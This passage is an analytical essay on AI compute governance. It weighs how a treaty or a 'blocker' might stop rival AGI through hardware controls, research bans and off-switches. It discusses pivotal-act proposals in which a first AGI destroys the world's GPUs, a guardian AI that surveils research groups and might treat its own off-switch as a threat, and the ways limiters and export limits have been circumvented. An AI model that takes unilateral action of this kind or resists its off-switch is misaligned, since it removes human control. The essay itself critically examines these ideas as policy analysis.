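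An AI research assistant on a home computer could read papers, write code and propose better methods, but it would have to test them on one card or find somebody with more. It would also run as a single copy taking 29 minutes a task, while a large company can run thousands of copies at once. Home inference therefore seems more likely to undermine the ban on research by making many small improvements possible than to produce a superintelligence on a home computer. This reasoning fails if Byrnes is right that an undiscovered brain-like method needs only one gaming GPU, because a single owner could then test the method and train the result.

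The one-year lag also depends on data centres. Alibaba trained the Qwen models on its own clusters before giving them away. INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10^22 FLOP for 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or six FLOP per parameter per token. At that rate, a model with 27 billion parameters and the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the draft treaty allows. An effective ban would therefore stop most new models of this kind. It would not affect models that people had already downloaded, which is a good reason to act before people can download one that can do AI research.

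### Gaming cards in servers, and old mining machines

When American rules cut China off from the best AI chips, workshops there took gaming cards apart and rebuilt thousands of them for use in AI servers, some with twice the original memory. The rebuilt cards are fairly good for inference, which needs little traffic between chips. They are worse for training, because Nvidia removed the fast connector between cards from its gaming range in 2022, so they have to exchange data through the motherboard. A blocker that counted only data-centre chips would miss these servers, but the draft treaty would cover them in clusters above its limit of sixteen H100s, equivalent to about 38 RTX 5090s.

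Cryptocurrency mining left behind another supply of graphics cards. Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used them until September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system without mining. Miners earned coins by doing simple calculations called hashes, and by the time of the switch they were doing roughly 900 trillion a second. An RTX 3080 does about 100 million, so the miners had the equivalent of about 9 million RTX 3080s, or a little over 1 million H100s if every card could do AI work as well as the 3080. Many could not, because they were older, had little memory, or came from AMD, whose cards of that time had no matrix units. Most of the cards were sold second-hand to gamers, so they are already part of the 10 million H100-equivalents above. Mining rigs also connect their cards by very slow links, so anyone who wanted to train AI on one would have to rebuild it first.

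Bitcoin miners, by contrast, use chips that compute only one particular hash and can't be reprogrammed to multiply matrices. A blocker can ignore these chips but not the buildings that house them, because the buildings could be refilled with AI chips. At 15 joules per trillion hashes, the efficiency of a modern mining fleet, Bitcoin's 943 million trillion hashes a second would take about 14 gigawatts, enough for over 10 million H100s with their servers and cooling. The sites have large grid connections, and the power companies expect them to run day and night. Several mining companies have already moved into AI by filling such sites with Nvidia's chips. The American company CoreWeave, which started out mining Ethereum, is now one of the largest specialist AI clouds.

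### Two attempts to restrict gaming cards

At the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the software licence for its gaming cards to forbid their use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency mining. Large cloud companies obeyed, but smaller firms still openly rent out gaming cards by the hour.

In February 2021, when miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't find any, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved the card's mining speed. Nvidia said the limiter was more than a software setting, because the chip and its software checked each other. Within three weeks, the company accidentally published a test version of the software that switched the limiter off. It extended the limiter to most of its other gaming cards that May. By August, mining programs could reach about 70% of a limited card's full mining speed, and in May 2022 they reached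 all of it. Ethereum ended mining four months later, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

The limiter lasted about fifteen months against hobbyists and small companies trying to earn a few dollars a day. Ethereum mining was also easy to detect, because it is one fixed calculation with an unusual pattern of memory use. AI training is mostly matrix multiplication, which games now also use to sharpen their pictures. A limiter would have to distinguish the two even if the owner rewrote the training program to look like a game. Partial success was also enough for Nvidia, which only wanted to make its cards less attractive to miners.

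The American government took a different approach in October 2023 by restricting exports according to speed. The limit was a total processing performance of 4,800, and the RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, so Nvidia could no longer sell it freely in China. That December Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, which did matrix arithmetic about 11% slower, just enough to get under the limit. Its successor, the 5090 D, was 29% slower at matrix arithmetic than the ordinary 5090 but ran games almost as well. In 2025 the government also restricted memory speed, and Nvidia made a third Chinese version with less memory.

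The rule worked on Nvidia's own sales, and every card it officially shipped to China stayed under the limit. But the rule did poorly at limiting what Chinese buyers owned, because shops elsewhere sold the full versions and resellers brought them into China. Cards sold there before the rule also stayed in the country. The 5090 D is still useful evidence for a blocker, because it suggests that a manufacturer can make a card much worse at AI without spoiling it for ordinary buyers.

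### What device control would involve

The easiest step would be a legal cap on the AI speed of new devices. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design nearly all the graphics chips in PCs, so a government would have to deal with only three companies, plus a few more for phones. At the current rate of purchases, replacing the old cards would take at least five years, and longer if owners kept them because they were better than the new ones. The cap would also have to drop whenever algorithms improved, and would eventually affect games and photo editing too.

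A sales register would work like the ones many countries keep for cars. Shops would record who bought each card above a certain speed, and owners would report when they sold or moved it. This would be practical for the top 1% or 2% of cards, but much less so for all 35 million sold each year, or for the second-hand trade, where people pay in cash.

Recalling old devices would be the hardest part. Australia's compulsory gun buyback of 1996 and 1997 collected about 650,000 guns, with a popular government behind it. Buying back a million RTX 4090s at $2,500 each would cost $2.5 billion, which is little compared with the cost of closing a chip factory, but many owners would keep theirs. Buying back all 175 million desktop cards at $300 each would cost over $50 billion and require a huge number of households to cooperate. If owners refused, the blocker would have to search homes or monitor what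 every computer runs, which are the kind of invasive measures MIRI refers to.

### Is the consumer exemption safe?

Scher and colleagues defend leaving consumers alone but warn that this can't last if research continues. They write that if the computation needed falls threefold each year, any verification that isn't draconian would work for only a few years, because "eventually, widespread consumer computers would become dangerous". After about three and a half years at that rate, one RTX 5090 could do what sixteen H100s, their limit, can do today.

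These two positions are consistent only if the research ban works. With algorithms frozen at their 2025 level, a home computer remains poorly suited to training a dangerous model, and a network of them large enough to matter would be hard to keep secret. A blocker would then gain little from registering gamers and would lose much of the public support it needs for everything else. The companion page relies on the same assumption, saying that its plan depends on stopping AI development soon.

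Exempting ordinary computers is harder to justify for inference, because a limit on clusters doesn't stop someone from running a downloaded model on one graphics card. A blocker that wants to stay out of people's homes would have to prevent anyone from publishing the parameters of a model that can do AI research, or from training a small copy of it. Once either happened, the blocker's only option would be to control the devices.

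A cheap register of the fastest gaming cards would be a reasonable compromise in the meantime. It would cover the hardware that is easiest to turn into servers and be far less intrusive than controlling all ordinary computers. It would probably miss most cards that people already own, and it would not affect laptops that can run the same models more slowly.

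## How far and for how long would the control have to reach?

How much hardware a blocker has to control depends on how long it has to prevent a rival AGI. A register of fast gaming cards might be enough for five years. If algorithms kept improving, it would not be enough for fifty, because much weaker machines would be dangerous by then.

### Four extents of control

A blocker could destroy the world's AI chips once, or close the chip factories so that nobody gets new chips. It could control new chips and hold every large cluster, as MIRI's draft treaty would, or it could control every computer.

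| What the blocker does | Who could do it | Delay for a rival | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys all AI chips once | An AGI that can find them; states could hit the large sites they know about | Six months to a year | The surviving factories, and any chips it missed |
| Closes new production | The few governments that host ASML, TSMC and the memory makers | A decade or more if the rival has no chips and no chip industry; almost none if it has 150,000 H100s | Existing chips, and China's own factories |
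| Controls new chips and holds all large clusters | The United States and China together | Years if algorithms keep improving, perhaps decades if they don't | Better algorithms, hidden clusters, or a member that breaks away |
| Controls every computer | A guardian AI, or something close to a world government | As long as the control lasts | Public refusal, or a fault in the blocker |

Destroying the chips once would achieve little. At the production rate forecast for 2026, the world's factories would need about a day and a half to make another 100,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the delay would come from finishing half-made chips and rebuilding data centres. Destroying the new chips every year would work much better, but the blocker would have to patrol permanently.

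Closing chip production requires agreement from the fewest governments. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could do most of it with American backing and without China's consent. This would work well against a country that has no chips, but for years it would hardly affect the leading AI companies, which are the most likely to build an AGI.

Only control of the large clusters would stop those companies. It would require cooperation from the United States and China, where most of the chips are, and inspectors at the sites for as long as the danger lasted. Scher and colleagues want to control these clusters but not home computers. Controlling every computer would close the remaining gaps, but it is hard to imagine an elected government attempting it.

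### Why the mandate might grow

Some people doubt that a blocker could stop at the large clusters. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows when it will be safe to build a superintelligence, so the blocker has to prevent one indefinitely.
2. A single success by a single rival, anywhere, means that the blocker has failed.
3. The hardware that a rival needs keeps shrinking.
4. The blocker therefore has to control smaller and smaller machines, until it reaches the ones in people's homes.

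MIRI's plan calls for an indefinite halt. The draft treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They also accept that one failure would be too many, and compare creating a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who thinks a rogue AGI would be bad but survivable could tolerate a few failures, and so would need a much smaller mandate.

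The shrinking can be put in numbers. Training Grok 4 would have taken 100,000 H100s about 58 days. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, the number of H100s that could do an equally good run in 58 days after t years is:

100,000 / r^t

The cluster shrinks tenfold every 2.1 years at 3x a year, or every year at 10x. The dates below count from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.

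| Hardware needed | Year at 3x | Year at 10x | Where the blocker would have to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 2027 | 2026 | Sites that satellites can usually find |
| 1,000 H100s | 2029 | 2027 | Buildings with the cooling of a hospital |
| 100 H100s | 2031 | 2028 | Shipping containers |
| 16 H100s | 2033 | 2029 | Offices with two servers |
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 2036 | 2030 | Bedrooms |

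An AGI might need 100 times as much computation as Grok 4 did, which would make every date about four years later if the requirement fell 3x a year and two years later if it fell 10x. The fall would probably also slow as the runs got smaller, so the dates in the bottom rows are more likely to be too early than too late. Even so, at either rate, satellites would stop helping a blocker within a few years if it allowed research to continue.

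The last step of the argument is weak. Shrinking hardware forces the blocker to extend its control into homes only if it cannot slow the shrinking, will not finish before the hardware is small enough to run at home, and cannot catch rivals except through their machines.

### Could a ban on research hold the hardware still?

Article VIII of the draft treaty would ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover research on decentralised training, better AI chips, and new kinds of AI that don't use machine learning. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research, even if the researcher and the chips were in different countries. Scher and colleagues mention that the ban might eventually have to include research into consumer hardware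 that trains AI efficiently, so the treaty could restrict the design of home computers without affecting the ones people own.

A ban doesn't have to stop progress completely. Suppose an AGI would need 100 times as much computation as Grok 4, or 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and a rival can manage only 10^24 FLOP, which is what sixteen unmonitored H100s do in two years. The computation needed then has to fall by a factor of 50,000 before the rival succeeds. For that to take T years, the yearly fall must be no more than:

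50,000^(1/T)

For the treaty to last ten years, algorithms could improve by at most 2.95x a year. This is almost the ordinary rate of 3x, so the treaty could last that long with no research ban. For twenty years the limit is 1.72x a year, and for fifty it is 1.24x. If AGI needs no more computation than Grok 4 did, the limits are 1.86x, 1.36x and 1.13x. A ban meant to last fifty years therefore has to stop almost all algorithmic progress.

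A single discovery could exceed such a limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Under a limit of 1.24-fold a year, a discovery of that size would use up nine years of allowed progress at once, and the treaty's inspectors might not learn of it until somebody had used it.

Governments have restricted research before, with mixed results. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in a private company. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot. Until 1996 it also restricted exports of encryption software as if it were a weapon, but by then strong encryption had spread over the internet. Knowing how to make a bomb is not much use without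 plutonium, whereas an AI researcher can test many ideas on a small machine.

There are few enough leading AI researchers for governments to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, place auditors in some organisations and pay former AI developers to do safer work. Most researchers would probably comply.

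But the ban is weakest against the kind of research that matters most to the expansion argument. Scher and colleagues concede that a search for an alternative to today's methods might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Inspectors would have no facility to visit, and downloaded models that can do AI research would make such a project even easier. A ban seems likely to slow the fall in the computing power needed for AGI a good deal, and to keep home computers out of the treaty for ten or twenty years if it starts before such models exist. Expecting it to keep them out for fifty years looks optimistic.

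### Could a time limit end the mandate?

A blocker whose power expired on a fixed date could not keep expanding its control indefinitely. Goertzel's AI nanny would have a limit of 200 years, which is far too long to keep the control out of people's homes. A limit of ten years would barely be short enough. If the computing needed for the same work fell 3x a year, two H100s could do the work of the Grok 4 cluster by the end of the ten years.

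When the mandate expired, the blocker would lose the power to stop a rival AGI, but the danger would remain. By then, almost any company could afford the computing power that only a handful could afford at the start. So a time limit helps only if somebody uses the time to find out how to build an AGI safely.

Some researchers think the blocker would need only a few years, because AI systems could do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues describe a plan in which AIs do ten years' worth of human research in one year. They think it might work if a sufficiently cautious developer tried it, but they call it an "irresponsible gamble". Early AGIs might not be good enough at alignment research, or trustworthy enough to do it. The blocker could finish while the hardware for a dangerous training run still filled a large building if the optimists are right, but otherwise no end date for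 the controls would be safe.

The draft treaty therefore sets conditions instead of a date. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a cautious, internationally monitored project was ready to start. This makes more sense than a deadline, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides whether the conditions have been met, and a blocker that wanted to keep its position could keep asking for more evidence.

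### Could a guardian AI watch projects instead?

A guardian AI might look for people who are trying to build an AGI instead of controlling hardware. This would work even if an AGI could be built on one laptop, or on a new kind of computer that no treaty had defined. It would also not require any restrictions on gamers' graphics cards.

A large project leaves many signs, such as job offers, power contracts and unusual purchases, but a small one may consist of three friends, their messages and some code. To find such a group, the guardian would have to read private conversations and judge what people intended to do. People would keep their computers but have less privacy than under a register of graphics cards. If an AI model on a home computer did the research by itself, there would be no conversations to read, so the guardian would have to inspect the computer.

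Watching projects is therefore an alternative to controlling hardware, but it requires at least as broad a mandate. It also needs an AI that can understand what every research group on Earth is doing, which brings back the problem of making that AI trustworthy.

### Critch's case against a lone blocker

Some people in the field have argued that the first AGI developer should carry out these plans. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) reconstructs the reasoning he had heard from dozens of people. In his account, they believe AGI could kill everyone unless its makers align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, they think one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

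Critch accepts the danger but not the conclusion, because the first group does not have to stop its rivals alone. On the way to AGI, it would probably develop other surprising abilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and they could then help regulate the rest of the industry.

He also thinks the plan does harm years before anybody acts on it. Other institutions would not want to work with a lab that meant to attack its competitors. As the lab grew, its staff would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. Competitors would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Once the lab had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use the system before someone could stop the lab.

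Critch thinks that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses that burn out electronics without an explosion. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to do it. In the sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many smaller acts, which would take more coordination but carry less extreme risk.

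Defenders of the pivotal act pointed out that by 2022 the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Yet the danger was easy to understand, there were ideas for regulating the research, and much less money was at stake than in AI. They saw no reason to expect a few demonstrations to persuade governments to do something much harder. One of them accepted that planning a pivotal act would cause every problem Critch described, but thought a single group was still many times more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together. Critch replied that this ignored the years of hostility the plan would create before anyone could carry it out.

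Neither side had much evidence, and "many times more likely" was only a guess. A commenter on Critch's post who had been sceptical at first later granted that the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping AI work, though a ban still looked unlikely. A middle position is that nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but a well-meaning group that finds itself able to perform one should do so. This avoids some of the harm, though competitors can't easily tell a lab that plans an attack from one that would only take the opportunity if it arose. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests that the two sides may differ mainly over whether anyone can name a plan that would work and that people would consider acceptable.

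Critics add that every government would regard the group as an enemy as soon as it melted the chips. To keep its victory, the group would need an AI that could hold off the world's armies, and such an AI would hardly be limited.

### Building around the definition

One suggestion is that the AGI could avoid a war by releasing tiny machines that destroy GPUs, do nothing else, and are very hard to eradicate. Critics replied that people would design a processor that the machines did not recognise as a GPU, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below American export limits.

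Defenders answer first that melting GPUs was only an example, which is fair to Yudkowsky but doesn't help anyone who wants a workable plan. Their better answer is to forbid things according to what they can do. The draft treaty does this for clusters, and its definition of an AI chip may include hardware that was designed for other uses but that an owner can repurpose. The treaty's technical body could also change the limits on training and cluster size immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council objected.

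A definition based on what a computer can do would deal with most attempts to get round the rules, as long as someone kept it up to date. Machines left to patrol the world on their own could not update it unless they were intelligent enough to make the judgement. But as algorithms improve, more and more ordinary computers can do what the rule forbids, so a blocker that closes loopholes this way also has to control more computers.

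### Countries that refuse to join

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind other countries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues in a post that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A country outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, its researchers could not rent the coalition's chips from abroad, and the chips it already had would wear out.

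The team would also give countries incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computers for harmless applications, and rich countries would cover much of the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials. The coalition would offer former AI developers paid work elsewhere, and would threaten to arrest researchers who moved abroad to break the rules.

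The team says its argument holds only if countries that already have very large numbers of AI chips join. The chips outside the United States and China at the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 36 clusters the size of the one in the Grok 4 example, and many of them could still be working ten years later. The team expects trade pressure to bring these countries in, since most of them depend heavily on the United States, China or both. That seems plausible for Japan or the Gulf states but less certain for a nuclear power such as Russia.

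Research in countries outside the coalition is another gap. The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that this research could eventually cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, but thinks a country with few chips would need many years. If the country's algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would make up for a tenfold hardware disadvantage in about two years and a thousandfold one in just over six. A country with few chips would presumably improve its algorithms more slowly than that, so "many years" may be right, but the coalition still couldn't ignore this research.

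The team's examples of how the world deals with countries that seek forbidden technology, North Korea and Iran, are not very reassuring. North Korea built the bomb despite severe sanctions. Iran has no bomb, but keeping it from building one has taken decades of pressure and repeated attacks. The Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

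### Force as a last resort

The draft treaty would allow similar attacks on AI projects. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that anyone was trying to build a superintelligence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It would first have to try other means, such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. It would have to publish its reasons, say which sites it was targeting and stop once the threat was over. The treaty would forbid it to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

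That promise would not bind a country outside the treaty. A small state might have to accept an air strike on a data centre, but a state with nuclear weapons could retaliate. The United States and China, the two states most likely to build a superintelligence, both have nuclear weapons, so threatening either with force would amount to threatening nuclear war. Scher and colleagues write that military action must remain available, because some leaders might wrongly see a superintelligence as a prize. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at ten per cent or more might agree with them, but someone who puts it at one in a thousand would probably regard the treaty as the greater danger.

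A mistake is also easier to make with chips than with missiles. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that nobody ever found, and an air force looking for a secret training run would have the harder task of judging what a building full of computers was calculating. The attacking member would make that judgement itself, and the Executive Council would review it only afterwards. In a race, waiting for better evidence would be risky, because a large cluster could finish its run within days.

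A member leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines, and it could still be targeted afterwards. These terms might work on a member with an honest grievance, but a government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to give notice.

### Who controls the controller?

The draft treaty holds the coalition's own members to the same limits as everyone else, which is a real safeguard. An AI developer that had melted everyone else's chips would face no such limits, because it would own the only ones left. The treaty also protects whistleblowers, who could report a member that secretly broke the rules.

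The treaty's governance is much less balanced. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could amend the treaty by unanimous agreement. Other countries could make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. The United States and China could therefore extend the rules to gaming cards or phones in every member country, and according to the expansion argument, they would one day have a reason to. Requiring most member countries to approve any lower limit on cluster size would slow this expansion, but it would also slow the treaty's response to a new algorithm.

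Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to stop the two leading members from cheating each other, although they did not include these in the draft. The United States and China could install off-switches in their large clusters that would let each country permanently shut down the other's. All new AI chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the most important data centres could be located in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the treaty.

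An off-switch would take away much of the reward for breaking out, because a government that expelled the inspectors would lose its declared chips before it could finish a training run. But the switch would have to survive a state's determined attempts to remove it, and in 2025 mechanisms that could do so were still years away. It would not affect hidden chips. Each side would also be tempted to threaten to shut down the other's AI industry during a dispute over trade or Taiwan, and a hacker who gained control of the switch could shut down both industries.

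Chips that need approval from several countries seem safer, because the approvals could lapse slowly enough for diplomats to sort out a mistake. They could also protect other countries from collusion between the United States and China. If only those two had to approve, they could agree to break the treaty together, and nobody could stop them. If five or six countries had to approve, the two would need help from others. But each extra country would also gain the power to blackmail the rest, so the number could not be very large.

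None of these devices would restrain a guardian AI that was much more intelligent than the people who controlled its off-switch. Goertzel's AI nanny would have a duty to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, and it might count an off-switch as one of them.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The international AI agreements reached by December 2026 were mostly agreements to talk. In September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the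 White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep people in command of the technology. He also said the two sides should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month and, Bessent said, agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

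None of these agreements limits training runs or requires chip counts or inspections. An incident channel would help a government that wanted to report an accident, but a government with a secret project would not use it to disclose the project. Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to grow in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building, and the dialogue could become the first stage. But Trump declared in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would include the treaty's later stages.

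At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for pacing and coordination in AI development. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. Narrower UN talks, on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, ended on 21 November in their fourteenth year. According to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but made no commitment to binding rules. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. A chip treaty would need the consent of the same military powers and would require much more of them.

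Some American lawmakers wanted to go further than their president. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a government department to police the industry. That bill was still only a proposal, while the chip-tracking and equipment rules in the annual defence bill were closer to becoming law. Those rules would not restrict the American clusters.
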